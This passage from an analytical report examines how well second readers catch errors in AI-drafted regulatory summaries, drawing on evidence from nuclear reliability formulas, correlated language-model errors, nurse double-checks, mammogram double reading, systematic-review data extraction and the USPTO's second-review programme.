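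The table applies the formulas to the six errors that the first reader missed, with *N* at 0.3. The last column divides the 100 hours needed to read all 400 passages by the number of errors the second reader catches.

| Dependence | Miss rate after a first miss | With *N* = 0.3 | Errors left, of six | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.30 | 1.8 | 24 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.335 | 2.0 | 25 |
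| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 28 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.65 | 3.9 | 48 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 6 | None caught |

The earlier assumption that the second reader catches 60% of the remaining errors therefore corresponds to moderate dependence. Eliminating that dependence would catch only 0.6 more errors. High dependence would miss 1.5 more and almost double the cost of each catch, so an agency should worry more about readers who have already seen the answer than about small imperfections in the procedure.

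The formulas also suggest that expertise cannot make up for high dependence. An expert who misses 10% of errors when working alone would miss 3.3 of the six errors at high dependence, while an average reader working independently would miss 1.8.

However, Herberger and Boring show that the formulas can violate the laws of probability when two people have different miss rates, as the readers do in this comparison. The draft originally contained 20 errors. An expert who misses 10% of them misses two, so he cannot miss 3.3 of the six that got past the first reader. The formula makes sense here only if seeing the draft makes him miss more errors than he would alone. Automation bias makes that plausible, but using the formula means assuming it without evidence. This objection doesn't apply to the figures in the table, because both readers there have the same miss rate of 30%.

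The levels are expert judgements. Swain and Guttmann considered a logarithmic scale, which made it look almost impossible for two people to fail together, and a scale with equal steps, which made the jump from zero to low dependence much too large. They settled on values that gave believable results for nuclear plants, called them interim, and told users to prefer real data where they had it. They had in mind people who operate valves and read gauges, not people who review documents. In 2021 the NRC published a newer model, which traces how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. For document review, the percentages help show how much independence could matter, but an agency would have to measure its own readers to find the actual effect.

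### What makes two readers miss the same error

According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or place, when they serve the same function, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure which of two levels of dependence applies should choose the higher one.

They illustrate the levels with a tax return. If a client gives a tax firm a believable but wrong record of expenses, the firm cannot detect the mistake, so dependence is complete. A second reader who gets only the draft and the text that the software extracted from the scan is in the same position. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice from top to bottom will probably repeat any slip, so dependence is high. Adding from bottom to top the second time lowers dependence, though he may still read a badly written 3 as an 8 both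 times. If he waits a day and starts again, his arithmetic is practically independent, but he will probably misinterpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

By this reasoning, a second reader from another team who counts patients in the original report might qualify as low dependence. But if the report uses "serious" in two senses, both readers could easily choose the same one. A written definition of "serious" would help more than another reader.

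Some errors are also harder for any reader to find. Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment at an electronics plant in which a first inspection found 45% of the defects and each of the next two found about 15% more. If the second inspection had been as good as the first and independent of it, it would have found 45% of the remaining defects, or about 25% of the total. It probably fell short partly because the first inspection had already removed the easy ones. Similarly, two readers who have never met will both tend to miss a patient mentioned deep in an appendix, so the dependence between readers will rarely be zero.

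Swain and Guttmann assume that, in routine work at nuclear plants, a second checker misses half of what the first missed, and they give no credit for any further checkers. They expected later checkers to see the task as make-work. Under this rule, the later signatures on an FDA review would add no protection against an error that two earlier checkers had missed. That assumption is reasonable as long as nobody records what each signatory checked.

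### Using another AI model as the second reader

A second AI model could check all 400 passages in minutes, which would remove most of the staffing problem. It can also work without seeing the draft. But it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing both models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

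Kim and colleagues also had some models grade the answers of others. A grader tended to accept wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. An agency that used an old, cheap model to check a newer one could therefore expect false alarms.

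The overlap can be even greater in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A person who investigated the disagreements could have used the correct answers that were outvoted.

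A second model exposes the first model's error if it gives a different answer, even a wrong one, provided that someone follows up on the mismatch. Suppose the second model is also wrong on half of the passages that the first model got wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, 30% of the first model's errors go unnoticed. If they match 87% of the time, about 44% do.

Other tests have found different amounts of overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared which of 500 calculation problems each model got right, and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models. An agency would therefore have to measure the overlap for its own models and documents. *Inferred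 Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes one method, in which each model answers every question five times and the researchers count how often two models give the same wrong answer.

None of these tests involved checking a long document. Multiple-choice questions also have only a few wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong should agree by chance less often on patient counts than on those questions. But two models given the same converted text will share any misread digit in it, so the second model should get the page image instead.

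Models may also favour text they wrote themselves, though the evidence is mixed. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. Large models favoured their own answers more when the models' names were hidden. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused bias with quality, because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) looks for ways to reduce the bias by exploring two factors, the style of the responses and the data used in the later stages of training.

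A checker from a different company than the drafting model is still the safer choice. At the FDA, a checker based on Gemini would have made sense only until Elsa switched to Gemini.

Moghaddam and Alipour would let AI screen studies only as a second reviewer, filter or sorting aid in research reviews with serious consequences, such as those behind clinical guidelines. People would still decide which studies to exclude. They cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT-4o extracted data well enough to serve as a second rater alongside a human, but not on its own. That arrangement ensures that a person has read the source, which may not be the case if Elsa drafts a passage and another model validates it.

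An AI checker is therefore better used in addition to the human second reader. It can check passages that would otherwise get no second reading, and a person can look into each mismatch. For passages that an approval depends on, it should run only after the second reader has locked in his answers. If he sees its flags earlier, automation bias may lead him to neglect the passages it did not flag.

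## Double-checking in hospitals and double reading in breast screening

Hospitals and breast screening programmes have measured how much a second check helps, and it has helped far more with reading mammograms than with checking medicines. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In much of Europe, two people examine every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray).

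### What nurses do when the rules require two checks

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks, partly because of a study by her own team at a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers noted what each nurse gave and how a colleague checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses nurses had double-checked then compared the notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

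The hospital's policy required independent checks for most medicines. It included a flow chart and told nurses not to give each other details that could influence the check. The policy applied to 3,563 of the doses, and two nurses completed a check on 94% of these. But only 36 doses (1%) got an independent check. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, for example because one nurse told the other the name of the drug. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

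The compulsory checks made no measurable difference. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the team estimated that a double-check lowered the odds of an error by 11%, but the true effect could have been anywhere from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Errors were also no less serious with a double-check. The rates are high because the team counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules, except bad timing.

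The comparison group had only 231 doses, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses rarely did them.

The results were better when nurses could choose whether to have a second check. The policy made the check optional for 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins, and nurses asked for one in 416 cases. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with the check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with it. Nearly all these checks were primed too, so a primed check may help when a nurse asks for it because she is unsure. However, nurses were more likely to ask when they weren't busy with another task, so calmer conditions may explain part of the difference despite the adjustment.

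Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a second. The team estimated that compulsory checks took 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital and cost about A$2.7 million a year.

Other studies are just as inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses complied. Of the 13, none measured whether patients suffered less harm, and only three reported whether and how they had separated independent from primed checks.

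Hospital records can't fill this gap. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, points out that a record of two nurses completing a check doesn't show that they checked independently or paid attention. The Sydney hospital's records would presumably have suggested a well-run policy, since nurses completed the vast majority of the required checks.

### A trial of independent checks

Westbrook's team then tested independent checking directly. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, reports a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in 41 pairs, each in a two-hour simulation with planted errors. Every pair did some rounds with one nurse checking alone and others with two nurses checking separately. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. The simulations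 included 1,160 doses and 640 opportunities to detect an error.

Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, while two nurses checking independently caught 77.7%. After adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with two nurses (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%). Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

Only experienced nurses benefited from double-checking. Those with at least five years of clinical work caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in independent double-checks. Nurses with less experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a double-check, a difference that could be due to chance.

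One reason is *social loafing*, in which people try less hard when they share a task. Among less experienced nurses, the error detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook writes that nurses working in pairs were 10% less likely to detect errors. This figure appears to describe each nurse's own performance, since the two checks together still caught more errors than a single one.

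If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would have caught about 89%. Pairs actually caught 77.7%, so the second nurse caught only about a third of the errors that a nurse working alone would have missed. In the example with 400 passages, a second reader who caught only a third of the remaining errors would find two of the six instead of 3.6, and each catch would take about 50 hours of reading.

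This comparison is rough because nurses in a simulation aren't reading study reports. Errors were also common in the trial, with more than one opportunity for error for every two doses. People who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking, so the effect could be smaller in daily work. Independent checks may not happen at all, since nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that such checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

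### Which errors get past two nurses

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient safety organisation, still defends independent checks. Its article *Independent Double Checks* cites studies in which these checks caught up to 95% of errors, and calculates that they could reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. But the 95% figure comes from studies of dispensing, medication carts and pharmacy orders, and other studies in the article report much lower detection rates.

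The results depend heavily on the type of error. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, emergency and critical care nurses treated an adult with sepsis. Every pair assigned to double-check noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those assigned to single-check. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs caught a wrong weight-based dose, compared with 9% with single checks. Nurses can identify a wrong vial by reading its label, but they have to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose.

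The instructions given to a second checker can matter more than having one. White and colleagues gave nurses a checklist to use when checking a colleague's work. The nurses caught 15% of the cases in which the medicine was meant for another patient when the checklist was general, and 80% when it listed specific patient identifiers to verify.

ISMP also distinguishes one person's slips, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as misreading a badly designed label. A colleague who checks independently will rarely make the same slip, but may well misread the same label.

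Emergencies make a proper check even harder. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were present when the nurses did their double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without realising it was wrong.

ISMP and Westbrook disagree about how strong the evidence is, but their advice is similar. ISMP wants independent checks only for the tasks, medicines and patients with the greatest risk of harm. Westbrook would let nurses decide when they need a double-check. She cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase, based on 40 months of data covering 4,417 children.

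### Two readers for each mammogram

England invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. Two trained readers, usually radiologists, each decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called *arbitration*. Some centres also use arbitration when both readers want a recall.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of results for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader spotted, or one for every 1,284 second readings.

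A second reader also raises more false alarms, but arbitration removed most of them. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women. Recalling every woman either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but after arbitration the rate was 4.08%. The English system found more cancers than a single reader would have and recalled about 5,400 fewer women.

The benefit to patients is harder to judge. The cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. They were also more often at a very early stage, and such cancers may never cause illness. Treating one might save a woman's life or expose her to surgery she didn't need.

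Without arbitration, a second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 screens, measured the effect of recalling a woman whenever either reader asks for it. The second reader increased cancers found from 616 to 698 and false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, which is between six and seven additional false alarms for each extra cancer.

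The result also depends on who does the second reading. In an older Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists read in various pairs. Double reading found 37 additional cancers, and the two radiologists who specialised in breast imaging found 25 of them. Arbitration can also lead to mistakes. In one case, the first reader flagged a cancer, the pair decided not to recall the woman, and her cancer was found before her next screening.

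### Hiding the first reader's decision

English centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. When a centre turns on blind reading, the software displays only the word "Entered" where the first opinion would be. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used this difference to compare blind and non-blind reading among 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first decision.

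When the first reader wanted a recall, blind second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases, and those who could see the decision disagreed in 33.0%. Some readers apparently went along with a colleague's recall that they would otherwise have rejected. Such cases could skip arbitration, where someone might have caught the false alarm. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women with blind reading and 4.16% without it. A slightly larger share of the women recalled with blind reading turned out to have cancer.

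When the first reader had not asked for a recall, seeing that decision made no difference to how often the second reader asked for one. Among women attending for the first time, the rate was about 2.3% either way. Blinding the second reader did not clearly increase the number of cancers found.

Blinding may not explain all of these differences. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, even though first readers had no earlier decision to see in either case. Centres that chose blind reading may have had better readers.

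The data also show how often two independent readers miss the same cancer. Women whose mammograms were read blind had 4,123 cancers, counting those that appeared within three years of a clear result. The second reader caught 78% of all these cancers, but only 27% of those the first reader had missed. With non-blind reading, the second reader caught 29% of the cancers the first had missed, so copying doesn't explain the overlap. Some of these cancers were probably too faint for either reader to see, and others had not begun to grow. Under the nuclear dependence formulas, the blind readers' overlap would rate as worse than high dependence, even though neither reader had influenced the other.

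Blinding made more difference in a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe, in which every disagreement led to a recall. Blind double reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for non-blind reading. It also had a lower rate of *interval cancers*, which women discover between screening rounds (1.5 per 1,000 screens, compared with 2.1), but a higher recall rate (3.3%, compared with 2.9%).

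### AI as one of the readers

Having two people read each mammogram requires many specialists, so screening programmes are testing whether AI can do some of the work. The largest finished randomised trial is Sweden's MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for almost 106,000 women. Two radiologists read the mammograms of half the women as usual. For the other half, AI software scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images, about 90% of the total, and two read the rest.

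The trial must be considered separately from studies in which AI had a different role. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, calculates a combined result for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, but advises against using it because the trials were designed to answer different questions. The table also includes PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, with results taken from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. PRAIM was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have affected its result.

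| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Chose which images needed two readers, and marked suspicious areas | 6.4 per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with two readers and no AI | 44% less reading |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Replaced one of two radiologists | 4% more than two radiologists (range 0 to 9%) | AI alone found about as many as two radiologists |
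| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Supported a single radiologist | 5.70 per 1,000, against 5.01 without AI | No significant change in recalls |
| PRAIM, Germany | Supported radiologists in double reading | 6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 without AI | Similar recall rate |

MASAI's main measure was interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* described as about 12% lower. The true difference could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so they could conclude that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

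AI did as well or better on the other measures. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without, counting all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups. However, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening and only 0.2 fewer found afterwards. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after the trial's follow-up ended, or perhaps never. The researchers also caution that they tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced.

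AI may help because it misses different cancers than people do. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software analysed the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, which two readers had cleared, and gave about 45% of them its highest risk score. Many healthy women also get that score, so it is not a diagnosis, but it could have prompted a closer look at these images.

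In the same study, a newer version of the software gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that readers had found, up from 87.1% with an older version. The share of interval cancers given the highest score stayed the same, so the update mainly improved the software on cancers that readers were already finding. An agency that tests a new version of an AI checker only on errors its reviewers have found could overestimate how much the update will help.

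Britain is now running a larger trial, EDITH, which began inviting women in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 of them at 30 sites over three years. It will test whether one specialist assisted by AI is enough to read most mammograms, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Staff will still make all clinical decisions, LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports.

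### Why the second check works better in breast screening

A second mammogram reader repeats the whole task with the same images, so she can find a tumour that the first reader never mentioned. But a nurse doing a double-check looks at a dose that a colleague has already prepared, often with the colleague standing next to her. The Sydney policy required the first nurse to be present during the check, which makes it hard for her not to give away the answer.

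Reading mammograms is also a separate job, whereas a nurse has to interrupt her own work to check a colleague's. Readers in England must examine at least 5,000 cases a year, but the repetition seems to do less harm than expected. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* reports that as readers worked through about 40 mammograms, they recalled fewer women without finding fewer cancers.

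The frequency of errors doesn't explain the difference. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women in the English study, while the Sydney reviewer counted 72 errors for every 100 doses that required a check. If frequent errors were enough to keep people alert, the nurses should have done better. But many of those errors were departures from rules, which the nurses may not have regarded as errors, whereas mammogram readers know what they are looking for.

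Mammogram readers also learn whether they were right. A biopsy normally shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and many missed cancers appear within a few years. A programme can use these results to compare readers and test changes such as blinding. By contrast, when two nurses check a child's drug dose, they may not hear about a mistake, because a child who gets slightly too much often shows no sign of it. ISMP notes that staff who rarely find errors come to doubt that checking is worthwhile.

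### What carries over to AI-written text

Regulators can copy the way screening programmes organise second reading. The Sydney hospital's written policy clearly explained independence, but nurses followed it for only 1% of doses. An agency that relies on a memo should expect similarly low compliance, especially near a deadline. Software can enforce independence, but the English screening system lets the second reader turn blinding off during a session, an option regulators should leave out.

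The second reader also needs time set aside for the task. A toxicologist who is asked to "take a quick look" between meetings is in much the same position as the nurse. Judging by the nurses in the simulation and the specialist radiologists in the Netherlands, experienced people make better second readers. Experience in the discipline may not be enough, though, because a senior reviewer may never have practised finding errors in AI-written text.

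White's checklist experiment supports giving the second reader precise written questions instead of a general request to check the liver data.

The 9% of cancers found by a second radiologist can't be used to estimate how many more errors a second reader of AI-written passages will find. A mammogram contains everything the reader needs for one yes-or-no decision, and that decision is quick enough to repeat for every woman. A drug review contains hundreds of claims based on thousands of pages. Repeating the work for a single section can take hours, so agencies will often have to limit themselves to checking claims against their sources, which is closer to what the nurses did.

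Blinding may matter more in document review than it did for mammograms in England. A second radiologist who knows her colleague saw nothing suspicious still has the whole image in front of her, but a reviewer who starts from a draft may never open an appendix that the draft left out.

The AI trials support using software to decide which material needs a second reading, but only if testing has shown that its scores are related to errors. MASAI's software scored images it had not produced, whereas Elsa writes the passages that need checking. An agency would need to run a comparable trial on its own documents before using an AI score to decide which passages only one person reads.

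It would also have to find out which errors both groups of readers missed, and regulators have no equivalent of interval cancers to reveal those errors. Reports of liver failure after approval may show that a drug is dangerous without showing that a reviewer's summary had 4 where the study report had 14.

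## Second review of documents in research, patent offices and courts

A misread document seldom comes to light by itself, unlike many missed cancers, but someone can reread it and work out the right answer. Researchers have repeatedly done this in experiments that directly measure errors in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question and often pool their results in a *meta-analysis*. Public bodies that introduced a second review have mostly counted applications approved or violations found, and those numbers can change even if nobody catches an error.

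### Two people extracting data from a study

To prepare a systematic review, people read each study and record on a standard form how many patients took part, what treatment they had and how many were harmed. This is called data extraction, and it closely resembles counting liver injuries in a trial report. Two people can share the work in two ways. In a primed check, one fills in the form and the other checks it against the study. In an independent check, each fills in a form alone, and they then compare the forms and settle any differences.

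Errors are common whichever method people use. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes a statistician's check of 42 reviews that found errors in half of them. Another team took two trials at random from each of 27 meta-analyses and found an error in at least one of the two in 63% of the meta-analyses.

A randomised trial with 26 pairs of extractors compared having one person check the other's form with having both work independently. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) reported that 16% of items were wrong with checking and 15% with independent extraction, which took about 66 minutes longer per study. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, an earlier report on the same trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues,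 put the median form at 121 items and counted both wrong and missing entries as errors. One percentage point is about one item per study. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, the pairs working independently spent roughly an extra hour per study to remove one more error.

An older and smaller comparison favoured independent extraction. Mathes and colleagues report that, across 30 trials, one extractor with a checker made 21.7% more errors (in relative terms) than two people working independently, who took 49 minutes longer. For omissions alone, the difference was 6.6% and could have been due to chance.

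These results support independent checks less strongly than one might expect from the experiments on automation bias. This may be partly because the form has the same fields for every study, so a checker can see a blank one and look for the missing number. A free-text summary of liver safety can leave out a patient with liver failure without showing a gap. A reviewer who has standard questions to answer may therefore need less independence than one who has only the draft. The 2019 trial's conclusion was that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items.

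The same trial also tested software that links each entry to its place in the study report. Checking with these links left 17% of items wrong and took 20 minutes longer than checking without them. This counts against the idea that source links make a second reading faster, but the extractors had to place the links themselves, while an AI drafting tool can add them as it writes. An agency would have to measure whether automatic links save the checker time, and on this evidence it should not expect them to reduce errors.

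The most discouraging figures are for data on harms, which matter most to a drug regulator. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, asked 100 people to extract counts of harmful outcomes from ten trials of medicines and ten of other treatments, in either order. Measured by study, the error rate was 64.7% for the medicines and 59.9% for the other treatments. After the participants cross-checked their work, the rates were still 44.9% and 39.5%. Cross-checking therefore eliminated extraction errors in about a third of the affected studies, and Tang and colleagues suggest that researchers consider a third extraction.

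Experience didn't help much either. In one study that Mathes and colleagues reviewed, people with minimal, moderate and substantial experience all got about a quarter of the items wrong, though the least experienced generally took longer. In the Sydney team's trial, by contrast, only the experienced nurses benefited from a double-check. An agency can't assume that its most senior reviewers will make the best second readers of extracted figures.

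Reducing errors does not always change the conclusions. In the study of 30 trials, the pooled results barely differed between the two methods, and neither method's results differed significantly from the reference in any of the six meta-analyses. In the 42 reviews that the statistician checked, every data-handling error changed a summary result, but none changed a review's conclusions. One wrong number is likely to matter less in a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, than in a drug approval, which may rest on two trials.

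For this reason, Mathes and colleagues would use double extraction mainly for the data behind the conclusions and accept less than that for patient characteristics and minor outcomes. Under the standards of Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, independent extraction is also particularly important for outcome data but not mandatory for study characteristics.

### AI in place of one extractor

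The next step was to have an AI fill in the form and a person check it. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tried this in six ongoing systematic reviews. Versions of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data, and a human reviewer verified them. Other staff extracted the same data without AI, and adjudicators judged the differences without knowing which method had produced each entry. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies.

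The AI-assisted entries were wrong in 9.0% of cases and the human-only entries in 11.0%. The rates of major errors were nearly the same, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without. The AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the team had trouble tracking time consistently. The comparison was not randomised, and deciding what counted as an error took judgement.

When either the AI-assisted or the human-only method recorded a value, it was right about 99% of the time. But the AI-assisted method found only 89.4% of the values it should have found, and the human-only method 86.5%. Missing values were the most common error in both. A person who verifies what the AI has extracted is therefore checking entries that are nearly all correct, while most of the remaining errors are missing entries.

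Omissions can start even earlier, when people decide which studies to read. In the randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, readers judged studies by their abstracts alone. An agency's tool can also leave out relevant documents when it retrieves them for a reviewer.

Smaller studies also suggest that AI assistance speeds up review, but their evidence on accuracy is less clear. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot in which two medical researchers got 85% of extraction tasks right with AI suggestions and 80% without, and took 83 seconds per task instead of 114. Two people are too few to show that others would gain as much.

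In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) tested their company's tool on clinical trial protocols, the plans that regulators review before a trial starts. Thirteen trial coordinators worked at least 40% faster with it. On its own, the tool extracted information with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for general language models given whole documents. However, the team used language models both to help settle the reference answers and to grade the results. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so this could inflate any AI tool's scores.

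Accuracy also varies from one document to the next. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a 2026 case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction was 72.9% accurate on average but ranged from 57.7% to 88.5% between studies. Wrong values were most common for costs, at about a quarter of the entries, and no study was extracted without errors. Elicit, which sells a tool for systematic reviews, reports much better results from a randomised trial, in which its software invented data for 1.0% of 5,100 items, the same rate as experienced people. That figure does not include missed items, which were the main type of error in Gartlehner and colleagues' results.

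None of these studies directly tests whether a person checking an AI does as well as two people working independently, which is what a regulator needs to know. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to test this, with publication planned for 2026. Using ten sleep medicine trials, one group verifies AI extractions and the other does human double extraction. Both extract group sizes and the number of patients who had an event, as in "4 of 612". In the AI group, the same participant runs the tool and verifies its answers, so the trial will not show what a separate second reader adds.

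Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that one person extract the data, an AI extract them separately, and a second person compare the two sets and resolve the differences. In their test, Elicit and ChatGPT scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on measures of how much they found and how much of it was right, and they invented data in seven cases, or 4% of the extracted data. An invented number does little harm in this arrangement, because it will almost certainly disagree with the first person's entry. Someone still has to do a full extraction by hand, so the AI saves only the second extraction.

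Extraction is also easier for AI than writing. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which AI-written summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly. If a trial enrolled only adults under 50, a summary might still say "the drug is safe in adults", and nobody could catch that error by comparing a form with a table. Error rates from these extraction studies are therefore a poor guide to how often AI makes errors in narrative passages.

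### The patent office's second pair of eyes

A patent examiner's work is similar to a drug reviewer's. The examiner reads an application, searches for *prior art* (earlier patents, publications or products that show the idea is not new) and decides whether to allow the patent. In the late 1990s, after a court confirmed that people could patent ways of doing business, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) received a surge of applications for such patents. The best-known example was Amazon's patent on one-click shopping. Critics accused the office of approving old ideas because they now ran on a computer.

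In March 2000 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) announced a second-level review, later known as the "second pair of eyes", for Class 705, its category for business methods (*Under Secretary of Commerce for Intellectual Property Dickinson Unveils New Initiative*, 2000). According to the office's description, quoted in Orozco's *Administrative Patent Levers* (2012), a reviewer spent about an hour on every application that an examiner wanted to allow, and flagged problems for the examiner or a supervisor. Applications that the examiner wanted to reject did not get this review.

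The approval rate then fell steeply. The table uses figures that Patently-O (2005) compiled from a presentation by the director responsible for these patents. The share approved is approvals divided by the sum of approvals and abandonments.

| Financial year | Approved | Abandoned | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 433 | 529 | 45% |
| 2002 | 492 | 1,400 | 26% |
| 2003 | 495 | 2,598 | 16% |
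| 2004 | 283 | 2,289 | 11% |

The number of approvals rose slightly until 2003, although people have read the falling rate as second reviewers blocking bad patents. The rate fell because applicants abandoned almost five times as many applications. Some presumably gave up after repeated rejections, and an examiner who knows that a colleague will scrutinise every approval has a reason to reject. Others may have lost interest when their internet businesses failed. In 2004 the number of approvals fell by 43%. Meanwhile, applicants kept filing more than 6,000 new applications a year, and the backlog grew to about 19,000.

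None of this shows how many decisions were wrong. The office had a separate quality unit that measured this by re-examining a sample of approved applications and reopening those it thought faulty. Orozco quotes the office as saying that the second review brought the share of reopened business-method applications down to zero in 2001, and that the unit reopened one in 2002. This is evidence of fewer errors, but the statement includes no earlier rate for comparison. The office had also begun to require examiners in this field to search a fixed list of databases, so the second review can't account for all of the improvement.

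The second reviewer and the quality unit could also both miss the same prior art. The office noted that the relevant evidence might be on a website, in a sales brochure or in a 120-year-old textbook. The National Academy of Sciences asked in 2004 whether examiners were still missing a good share of it. A reviewer can find a weak argument in an hour with the examiner's file, but the file holds no trace of a textbook that the examiner never opened. A low reopening rate can therefore mean either that the patents were sound or that nobody had searched where the relevant evidence was.

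Critics disagreed about whether the office had a quality problem. Allison and Tiller's *The Business Method Patent Myth* compared most internet business-method patents issued by the end of 1999 with patents in general and argued that the criticism had no empirical support. IPWatchdog's *Second Pair of Eyes Fails Innovation in the US* (2009) blamed the office for years of refusing patents or delaying decisions. It linked this to falling share prices in technology and pharmaceuticals, but share prices have too many other causes to be evidence about examiners.

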